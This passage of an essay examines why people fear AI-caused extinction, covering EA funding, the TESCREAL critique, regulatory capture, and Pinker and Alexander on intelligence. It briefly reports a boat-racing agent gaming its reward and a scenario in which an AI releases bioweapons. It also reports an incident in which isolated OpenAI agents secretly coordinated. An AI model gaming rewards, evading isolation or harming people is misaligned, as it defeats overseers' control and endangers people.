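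Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many Rationalists read, replied that nobody should ever use a number as small as 10⁻⁶⁵. He reached a similar figure by multiplying the odds that a researcher wins the lottery twice in a row, that a presidential election is tied, and that then, in one particular second, a tornado picks up the researcher, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. He argued that anyone who gives a charity better odds than that can't escape Bostrom's conclusion by adding zeroes after the decimal point. He also said that the AI risk movement neither depended on such arguments nor used them often. Carey quoted a comparison with volunteering on an American presidential campaign, which nobody calls a mugging even though a volunteer's chance of changing the result is between one in 10 million and one in 100,000.

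Alexander is right about the number, but a charity might also increase the risk, for instance if its research helped companies build more capable systems. Then nobody would know whether to multiply the 10⁵² lives by a small positive number or a small negative one. Matthews had raised this possibility too. Carey answered that lobbying and forecasting don't speed AI up. That is fair, but much of the money has gone to technical research.

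The enormous numbers matter less now than they did in 2015. For someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade, the 8 billion people already alive are reason enough to act. Cutting the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 80,000 of them on average. Someone who rejects his estimate can still object, as Matthews did, that people made up the probabilities.

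Matthews (2026) has since changed his mind, and in *The AI people have been right a lot* he calls it extremely obvious that he was wrong. He had taken the silence of universities, banks and insurers as evidence that there was little to fear, and he now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he assumed. At the conference he met Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Matthews is also impressed by the community's forecasts. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews says the actual figure is on course to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

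Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, the main funder of the cause he criticised, which believers in the class-position theory will notice. His retraction is also narrower than its title suggests. He says he should have been open to the idea that AI would matter enormously, but he doesn't say he should have accepted anyone's estimate of the danger. A commenter in a forum discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot* made a similar distinction, agreeing that the community had been right about AI's progress but calling its effect on the risk "a different debate". Matthews doesn't return to the question of class.

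### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, think a worldview drives the pursuit of AI. In a 2024 paper they named it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence fairly soon, and cosmists hope to spread intelligent life through space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the acronym began as a convenience, because people like Bostrom belonged to so many of these groups that listing them became unmanageable.

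*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the argument, which begins with Francis Galton and his followers, who wanted to improve humanity by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and one of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, popularised the word in 1957. By the 1990s genetic engineering had made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres call the enthusiasm for this a second wave of eugenics. They argue that the other six ideologies in the bundle share transhumanism's ancestry, many of its members and its preoccupation with IQ. As evidence of discriminatory attitudes, they quote leading figures and point to support for Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence.

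On this account, artificial general intelligence (AGI) continues the same project of creating a superior being. Billionaires including Musk, Bankman-Fried and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz have funded it. Gebru and Torres also object, independently of the history, that engineers can test a product with a definite purpose but nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. A company that describes AGI as a safety problem can also call itself a safety organisation while it builds AGI.

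Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, describes a more specific way the philosophy could serve the industry. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers failing to reach technological maturity as well as extinction, so a fair and sustainable society that stopped making major advances would count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts this definition can fear AI and still feel obliged to build it.

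One objection to the TESCREAL bundle is that it groups together people who want opposite things. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan agrees that Silicon Valley's arguments rest on shared premises that outsiders can see more easily, much as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while Andreessen thinks a delay would cause deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the stars. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, a position much closer to Yudkowsky's than to Andreessen's. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is over facts, since a person who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy.

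Gebru and Torres allow for some of this. According to Globaia's notes on their paper, not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views, and many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. The caveat is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If the theory covers people who want to build AGI, people who want to ban it and people who have never heard of Extropianism, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

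The history is better supported than the claim about causes. Yudkowsky and Bostrom began on transhumanist mailing lists, and people in these circles do talk a great deal about intelligence. But the ancestry of an idea is, on its own, weak evidence about the people who hold it now. Galton also introduced correlation, and researchers who use it aren't eugenicists for doing so. Quotations from living people are better evidence of prejudice, but only against the people quoted, not everyone who shares one of seven labels with them.

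### Fear as advertising

AI companies could profit from fear of AI, whoever felt it first. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to how news outlets decide who counts as an expert. Philip Ball, who quotes her in Prospect, says journalists listen wide-eyed to anyone from the industry because optimists and doomers alike proclaim the technology's awesome power. Critics who doubt that power get ignored or put in the "sceptics box".

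A September 2026 essay in Defector made the accusation much more angrily. Its writer noticed that almost everyone who predicts doom from inside an AI company keeps working there. He concluded that they want the public to stop asking whether to build such systems and ask only how to build them. He compared this to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from Rationalist circles in which a future AI punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help create it. In both cases, he thought, people treat one possible future as settled and then submit to it. He allowed that the researchers might sincerely believe what they say.

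The academic critique *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays that present AGI as the next in a series of historical ages, which makes decisions by particular companies and investors look like something nobody chose. Despite the grand language, AGI can be an ordinary commercial target. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

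Extinction is also a convenient danger for a company to discuss. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) observe that the risk of extinction has no effect on profits in the near term. If AI stays under control, the company makes money, and if it doesn't, money no longer matters. A rule about copyright or electricity, by contrast, would soon cost the company money.

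If fear were mainly advertising, we would expect companies to describe AI as dangerous and unstoppable, and to avoid anything that might slow it. The record is mixed. Defector's writer said that alarmists inside the industry overwhelmingly didn't want a slowdown, but within days of Coxon's resignation the heads of several companies were calling for one. Calling for a slowdown is easy, and one that applied to everybody would leave the leading companies ahead. But Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in a blog post in early 2015, before OpenAI existed and before he had any AI product to sell.

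Companies can also generate excitement about AI without warning that it is dangerous. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) compares OpenAI's talk of "massive risks" with Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down would be a form of murder, since AI could prevent so many deaths. Both present AI development as a moral duty. Andreessen's version doesn't frighten customers or attract regulators, so a company that only wanted hype would do better to use it. Advertising can explain why a company tolerates alarming statements from its staff, but it doesn't explain very well why the staff believe them.

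### Capitalism in a mirror

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang offered a psychological explanation in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He started from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang said that technology companies behave like this, single-mindedly pursuing growth and market share with no regard for the damage. When their executives try to imagine a superintelligence, he argued, they imagine ruthless capitalism because they can't picture intelligence working any other way. He thought they lacked insight, in the psychiatric sense of being able to recognise one's own condition.

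Chiang's theory fits Musk better than it fits the people he got the idea from. Bostrom was an academic philosopher and Yudkowsky ran a small nonprofit, and neither had a market to dominate. Chiang could reply that they had absorbed capitalism like everybody else, but then his theory would no longer explain why only a few people were frightened.

Chiang's comparison can also support the fear. Companies consist of people who have consciences and must obey the law, yet some companies still pursue a crude target long after it has begun to hurt others. A very capable machine with a crude target and no conscience would hardly be safer, especially if one of those companies had trained it. Chiang gives good reasons to distrust executives who propose themselves as humanity's guardians, but he doesn't show that machines would behave better than the companies that build them.

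### Distraction

Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and worries that if we build regulation around "a future fantasy, we lose sight of where the real power lies". The existing problems Ball lists include machine-made junk online, the theft of creative work, data centres' energy use and job losses. *Effective obfuscation*, by the technology critic Molly White, makes the same complaint about both effective altruists and accelerationists. People who expect AI to soon turn everyone into paper clips or cure every disease have little time for today's underpaid data workers.

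Some people who fear extinction rank it above other problems. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quote the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI risk, saying that once we are all extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Building on the TESCREAL paper, they argue that the AI safety community leaves racism out of its idea of catastrophe because of where its ideas came from.

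They also tried to measure the neglect by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of the papers to 6.4 per cent and overtook ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

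Part of this contrast comes from how the papers were sorted. Each paper received one label, and Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on the harms AI causes to people and groups. A paper on racial bias would therefore usually be labeled ethics, even if its writers considered it safety research. Safety's growing share also doesn't prove that the number of ethics papers fell, since the conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

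The evidence about company policy is harder to explain away. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that specify which findings about a model would require them to add safeguards. The frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Most do not require added safeguards if a model discriminates by race in housing or hiring, although Nvidia's and Cohere's cover discrimination to some extent. A company can therefore comply fully with its framework while its products cause the kind of harm that AI ethics researchers study.

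Public concern doesn't seem to be a fixed quantity, though. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Research money and legislators' time are more limited than public concern, so Stilgoe could still be right about governments.

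### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's 2023 essay contains the best-known version of the claim that companies can use fear of AI to gain a monopoly. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed that American bans on selling alcohol benefited two groups. Baptists supported the bans on principle, and bootleggers profited because the law shut down their legal competitors. Andreessen argued that the Baptists of AI sincerely fear catastrophe, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to license a few large companies and keep out start-ups and free, open models. He added that some apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, because they receive salaries or grants for spreading alarm, and warned that the bootleggers usually win.

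Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $50 million a year for tests, audits and lawyers. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would have to close. The big company may gain more from losing a competitor than it spends on compliance, in which case it would welcome the law even if its executives didn't believe AI could cause human extinction.

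David Sacks applied the theory to Anthropic in October 2025, when he was still advising the White House. He accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, took up the argument in September 2026. It divides the doomers into Bay Area ideologues and a corporate camp led by Amodei, whose version of the danger suits a share offering that could reportedly value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Its writer believes that most doomers are sincere, and that both camps see themselves as the right people to be in charge and want to be.

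If the theory is right, large companies will support rules that hurt small rivals and oppose rules that mainly restrain themselves. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder California law whose strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to support such a law. A capture theorist could reply that revenue thresholds tend to fall over time, and that a company that helps write a mild law will have more say over the next one.

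Regulatory capture is a better objection to particular laws than to the fear of AI itself. Licensing could entrench a few companies even if the danger is real, and a government might have to accept that, as it does when it lets very few companies run nuclear power stations. The accusation of self-interest also doesn't fit Yudkowsky's proposal well, because a ban on advanced AI would close every developer, including the companies accused of seeking regulation for profit. The people who make the accusation have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and light regulation would be good for its returns.

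### Who pays for AI safety

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Loi and colleagues put its spending on AI safety research at $336 million. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, reported that his donations funded $51 million in grants across all his causes in 2024. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on Bankman-Fried's fortune, had committed about $160 million to projects on AI, pandemics and other subjects by September 2022. Its staff resigned two months later, when the FTX exchange collapsed.

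These sums are small by the industry's standards. Coefficient Giving's $336 million is about a two-thousandth of the AI infrastructure spending that Matthews expects for 2026 alone. Anyone who mainly wants to get rich from AI would do better to build it. But the same sum can pay a large share of the salaries in a small research field and buy access to policymakers. Loi and colleagues describe how an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

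The next donors may be the staff of AI companies. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. If the company is worth $2 trillion, an employee who owns 0.001 per cent of it has $20 million. That employee has a strong reason to want the company to succeed, and a safety group that hopes for a donation has a reason to soften its criticism of the company. Some of the earlier donors have a similar conflict of interest. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and FTX later put about $500 million into the company.

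Whether money produced the belief in AI risk varies from person to person. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about superintelligence years before anyone could make a good living from it. Moskovitz had his Facebook fortune before his foundation took an interest in AI, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, began as a sceptic. Karnofsky published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016) that his views on AI risk had changed "fairly dramatically". He had first assumed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying, but lost that confidence as he got to know them.

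In a 2023 paper on the movement's early writings, Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argued that effective altruism had from the beginning talked to the public and new recruits about global poverty while its core community was committed to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's programme. If she is right, Matthews misread the conference in 2015, and rich donors didn't buy the movement's interest in AI, because that interest predated most of them. Her account also implies that the movement misled people about its purpose. Karnofsky's early scepticism suggests that the core was less united than she thinks.

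People who arrived later had more to gain financially. *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* (Matthews 2022) calls the movement a "multi-billion-dollar complex", and by then a student who found its arguments convincing could expect grants, fellowships and jobs. Wenar (2024) writes that the philosophers captured some billionaires, "who in turn captured the philosophers". Money can shift the balance of opinion in a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 20 students in 100 find the case for AI risk persuasive and a donor pays only those 20 to continue. Ten years later nearly all the specialists will be believers, and a newcomer may take their agreement as evidence for the case, though it only reflects whom the donor chose.

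### People who gave something up

Some people who worry about AI risk have given up money to act on it, which suggests that the worry is not only a way of getting ahead. Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic. Marketplace reported that Matthew Khoriaty had turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship with an AI safety nonprofit at a third of the salary. A sceptic could say that such a fellowship may lead to a better-paid job, and that people also value their friends' respect. But a theory that counts a large pay cut as self-interest can explain any choice.

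When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened in its exit papers to take back equity that departing staff had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, the company dropped the terms and Kokotajlo kept his shares. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation.

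A company that saw its employees' fear as good publicity would have little reason to pay for their silence. But the agreements covered all kinds of criticism, and a company might welcome vague talk about how dangerously powerful its products are while still fearing a specific account of its own carelessness.

As Defector's writer complained, most worried employees have neither resigned nor taken a pay cut. Some may think they can do more good by staying, and some may not want to lose the money. Either way, their shares give them a reason to sound calm. Coxon said senior staff sounded measured in the press but admitted their fear in private, and Marks said the more senior people at Anthropic tended to be more worried. Senior people usually own the most equity, so if both men are right, self-interest at the companies hides the fear more than it creates it.

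## The argument from the habits of computer science

Other critics attribute the worry about AI to habits of thought learned in computer science, rather than to self-interest. Computer scientists learn to reduce a problem to its essentials and to state a goal so precisely that a machine can pursue it. This works very well on computers, but critics say that when the same people think about society and the future, they see optimisers everywhere and end up fearing a superhuman one.

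### Leaving out the setting

Beginners in programming soon learn to use a function without knowing how it works, as long as they know what goes in and what comes out. Nobody could write a large program without this abstraction. *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) defines abstraction as leaving out some details and emphasising others for a particular purpose. It calls an abstraction ungrounded when it removes something the purpose depends on, or when it puts people at risk in the setting where someone applies it.

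Their example comes from an introductory data science course in which students had to predict insurance risk from medical records. The assignment told students to delete patients whose data lay far from the norm, and to discuss how this might affect those patients. An automatic grader marked the work, so students had to delete the patients anyway. The three researchers, now graduate students at Cornell and Stanford, noticed that people like themselves were among those deleted. Their paper relies on their own memories, which they discussed for 16 hours, so it illustrates the habit but can't show how common it is.

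Philip Agre described a similar training much earlier. He earned his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s and looked back on it in "Toward a Critical Technical Practice" (1997). He wrote that AI researchers would take an ordinary word such as "planning", give it a formal definition and build a program that met the definition. Then they used the word in its ordinary sense again, as if the program had explained how people plan. Agre thought people mostly improvise their way through daily life, and he found it hard even to say so in the field's vocabulary. When he began reading philosophy and sociology, he kept trying to turn the texts into designs for machines. He wanted researchers to keep building things while also questioning the assumptions they built on. He also observed that insiders answered almost any criticism by saying the critic had missed some basic technical point.

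In 2019 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and four colleagues listed five "abstraction traps" in "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems". They were writing about attempts to make algorithms fair, such as the software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The table illustrates each trap with an example from a criminal court.

| Trap | What designers get wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
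| Framing | They model the software but not the whole system that has to be fair | They check the scores for bias and ignore what judges do with them |
| Portability | They reuse a tool where its assumptions don't hold | One county adopts a score based on another county's arrests |
| Formalism | They replace a contested idea with a formula | They define fairness as equal error rates, though defendants also want a chance to answer the evidence |
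| Ripple effect | They overlook how the tool changes the people around it | Judges become harsher because they are afraid to ignore a high score |
| Solutionism | They assume that the best answer involves technology | The court buys a better score when it could jail fewer people before trial |

The framing trap is also easy to find in research on extinction, though Selbst and his colleagues weren't writing about that. A researcher can study whether a model has the right goals and leave out the company that trains it, with its deadlines and customers. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticise the AI safety community for this, drawing on safety science, the study of disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A rubber seal failed on the Challenger, but some people at NASA and its contractors had known that it might, and the organisation didn't act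 on what they knew. Accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. Kroll and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole system of people, incentives and machines, so nobody can establish it by testing a model alone.

### Turning a goal into a function

An optimiser needs a number to maximise, but what people care about often isn't a number. Kroll and colleagues retell a well-known case from American health care. Developers were building a model to identify the sickest patients for extra care. They had no direct measure of how sick a patient was, so they used the cost of the patient's treatment.

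Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 of treatment a year and the other only $6,000, because she has trouble getting appointments. If extra help goes to everyone whose predicted costs are above $8,000, she misses out, and a more accurate prediction won't help her. Black patients in the United States were often in her position. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the problem in 2019, calculated that correcting it would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 per cent to 46.5 per cent. The developers had worried about bias, but they didn't see that they had introduced it by choosing to predict costs.

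Critics see the same habit in the longtermist calculations that Dylan Matthews attacked, which measure the future's value by counting lives and then maximise that count.

### One method for every field

Meredith Broussard, a data journalist who used to develop software, coined the term "technochauvinism" for the belief that technology is always the solution. In *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018), she describes having held this belief herself. She wrote a program to find out whether Philadelphia's public schools had the textbooks that matched the state's standardised tests. The program could help count missing books, but she found that the schools had unreliable records and too few books, and that many had no money to buy more.

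Engineers in other fields also assume that what worked in one place will work in another. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem for its 737 MAX airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. Kroll and colleagues write that the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and that a series of fatal accidents followed. This example of the portability trap involved no machine learning, which makes it harder to blame the habit on computer science in particular.

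Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has long been sceptical of AI-risk concern, thinks that believers apply one way of reasoning to everything and ignore findings from other fields. In a passage reposted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he calls their discussions "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI", sociology and the history of technology. For this objection to work, a critic has to name a finding from one of those fields that would change the conclusion. Kroll and colleagues do that with safety science, though they conclude from it that organisations tend to underestimate risk.

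### Numbers for events without precedent

In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos had to judge whether the first atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. No such bomb had ever exploded, so they had no record to go on. They calculated whether nitrogen fusion could sustain itself and found the margin of safety satisfactory. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski opens *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a sceptical talk, with this story. He says the physicists could trust their answer because the laws governing nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. An unprecedented event can therefore have a well-founded probability if someone derives it from a theory that has passed other tests, but nobody has such a theory of superintelligence.

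In a 2023 post, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at one in three, and he has more recently put it at one in five. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, remarks that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. He takes the Rubio figure from a betting market, where people lose money if they are wrong, while Alexander's figure has no such check. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", and Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on the two men's dispute, awards Pinker a point for the phrase.

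Putting a number on the risk of extinction tells a listener more than describing it in words, even if the number only expresses a feeling. Someone who calls extinction "a real risk" could mean 1 per cent or 50. But the number misleads listeners if they mistake it for a measurement, which was also part of Josh Marshall's complaint when he compared these figures to start-up pitches.

In the 2023 passage, Pinker also objects that believers build "a chain of abstract reasoning" and add one dubious assumption after another. Long chains do lose probability quickly. If an argument has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has about an 11 per cent chance. But that is roughly the figure that Evan Hubinger gave for extinction within a decade, and it frightened many people. If each step has a 50 per cent chance, the whole argument has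 only a 0.1 per cent chance. Pinker therefore needs to show that several of the steps are quite unlikely, not just that there are many of them.

The multiplication also assumes that only one chain of events leads to disaster. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply the small chances that individual parts will fail, get a tiny result and stop worrying, though the parts can interact in ways that nobody included in the calculation.

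### Judging outside one's field

In his 2019 paper "Epistemic Trespassing", the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term for experts in one field who pass judgement in another where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as medicine. Trespassers often lack both the other field's evidence and the skill to assess it, and success in their own field makes this hard for them to notice. Ballantyne thinks trespassers should usually be much less confident, but he doesn't tell all experts to keep to their own fields, because many questions need several fields at once.

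Whether AI could cause human extinction is partly a question outside computer science. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called "AI 2027" in April 2025, with Scott Alexander among its writers. In one of its two endings, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, waits until they have infected almost everyone and then triggers them with a chemical spray. A virologist is better placed than a programmer to judge whether anyone could make such weapons. Whether governments would notice in time is partly a political question, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't answer it.

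Gary Marcus applies this standard to Jacob Coxon. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says that Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but that some of his other claims are outside his expertise. Marcus also defends Coxon against people on the right who, he says, spread lies about Coxon's career.

The charge also applies to critics. Commenters in the forum thread *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complain that Pinker has argued about AI for years without learning its basic concepts. They mention corrigibility (an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off) and instrumental convergence (the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources). Agre said insiders always make this kind of complaint. But the commenters have a point, because overlooking instrumental convergence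 affects Pinker's conclusion. He mocks the idea that a clever tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", but the argument he is attacking requires only a goal that is easier to reach with more power.

Outsiders can also be right. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and many palaeontologists resisted the idea for years. Alvarez worked with his geologist son and two chemists, and they had measured a layer of iridium that the palaeontologists had to explain. A computer scientist who forecasts a plague, or a psychologist who says that machine learning will stall, would be more convincing with some measurements and the help of experts in the relevant field.

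### The machine with a badly specified goal

Critics who accuse computer scientists of seeing the world through their own tools most often cite Bostrom's paper-clip machine. The argument behind it is older. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has since made the warning more precise, saying that if a formula leaves out something people value, a machine that maximises the formula will often push the missing thing to an extreme.

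Suppose a machine controls 100 plots of land and can use each for a factory or a farm. Its designers score it by the number of factories, F. People need both factories and farms, so their welfare is F × (100 − F), which is highest at 50 factories, where it equals 2,500. If the machine starts there and can convert only five plots, welfare falls to 55 × 45 = 2,475, a loss of 1 per cent that people might not notice. If it can convert them all, it builds 100 factories and welfare falls to zero. The machine is scored the same way in both cases and has no ill will in either. A more capable machine does more damage because it comes closer to maximizing the wrong formula.

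Something like this has happened on a small scale. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, described a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, expecting it to finish the race. Instead, it found a lagoon and circled there, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but still scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

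Critics think this way of describing the danger turns a political question into an engineering one. The story starts with a machine that already has a goal, so it leaves out who chose paper clips, who would profit from them and who could have refused. Calling the goal "badly specified" also suggests that a good specification exists, though people disagree about what they want and no formula will settle that disagreement. Selbst and his colleagues would call this the formalism trap. Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions about risk "from AI" as such, because they think disasters arise within particular organisations. In their view, alignment research mostly makes products work better, and the people who do it mistake that for safety.

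Defenders answer that the paper-clip story is a warning against trusting formulas. Russell tells it to persuade his own field to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He wants machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore ask permission and accept being switched off. Critics and defenders agree here more than either side usually admits. The hospital case that Kroll and colleagues use against the industry has the same structure as the paper-clip story, since a competent system optimized a convenient number and hurt the people whose needs it left out. Raman and colleagues call nearly the same fault "purpose abstraction", which occurs when the way researchers carry out or evaluate a project no longer matches its aim.

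Pinker doubts that anyone would build such a machine. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), he says that no complex technology serves one goal and ignores everything else, and that even his food processor has a safety guard. He accuses Russell of imagining an outlandish technology without safeguards and then announcing that it needs them. This is a fair reply to the literal story but less convincing about the general problem, because engineers can guard only against dangers they foresee, and the hospital model's developers missed its bias even though they were looking for bias.

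The story is also dated. Nobody types a single goal into a language model, and a model asked for paper clips can explain why it shouldn't kill customers for raw material. Defenders reply that a system can know what people want without acting on it, as a swindler does. They also point out that parents can raise children without a formula for goodness because children already want much of what their parents want, and nobody knows how to give a machine that start. The worry is now about goals that developers instil indirectly and can't inspect. Pinker's advice not to build a single-minded machine is hard to follow if developers don't know what goals they have given it.

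The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and coordinate. OpenAI had failed to predict what its systems would do. It also noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it, which is the kind of organisational failure that safety scientists study.

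Some critics skip these arguments and point to a resemblance, saying that people who optimise for a living naturally imagine an optimiser that destroys the world. Alexander answered Ted Chiang's version in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He argued that anyone can find such resemblances for anything, and parodied the method by claiming that superstar physicists imagine stars that suck in everything around them because they themselves absorb money that ought to go to the humanities. Black holes exist all the same. A resemblance between a job and a fear may suggest where the fear came from, but a critic needs other evidence to show it.

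### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

A badly specified goal threatens humanity only if the machine can defeat people who try to stop it. Believers usually describe such a machine as much more intelligent than people. Pinker thinks it is a basic mistake to treat intelligence as a quantity like height.

Pinker and Alexander had already disagreed about AI in 2022, when OpenAI's best-known model was GPT-3. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalls emails in which Pinker, Marcus and two others were more impressed by the model's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He praised Alexander warmly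 but stood by his own claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the paper-clip machine.

Pinker argued that the scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals to dull humans, clever humans and AI, and ends in omniscience. He said that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments. According to a summary of the letter by the Chinese technology site ITHome, he also said that the scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and admitted that he had underestimated what language models would be able to do and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyber attacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful engineering, independent oversight and human control.

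Alexander had once advised people to treat Pinker as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and to judge the ideas, according to the quotation page *Steven Pinker*. He was less detached in his reply to the letter, calling Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable, but he began with the arguments. He said he needed no theory of intelligence, only the obvious fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argued that if the same process keeps producing better models, one will eventually be more intelligent than people. He accepted that progress will level off at some point, but saw no good reason to expect that to happen just below human ability.

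He supported this with Pinker's record. In 2022 the sceptics emphasised that GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two trophies on a table. GPT-4 could, and OpenAI now claims that an internal model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". These failed expectations are a good reason to discount Pinker's sense of what AI can't do. They don't refute his claim that intelligence consists of many mechanisms, since those mechanisms could all have improved.

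Alexander's evidence on that point is statistical. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Pinker accepts this for humans. Alexander cites studies that find something similar within rats and across species of primates, and suggests that the factor may depend largely on the number of neurons. For AI, he cites Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who found that a single factor accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on tests from grammar to software engineering.

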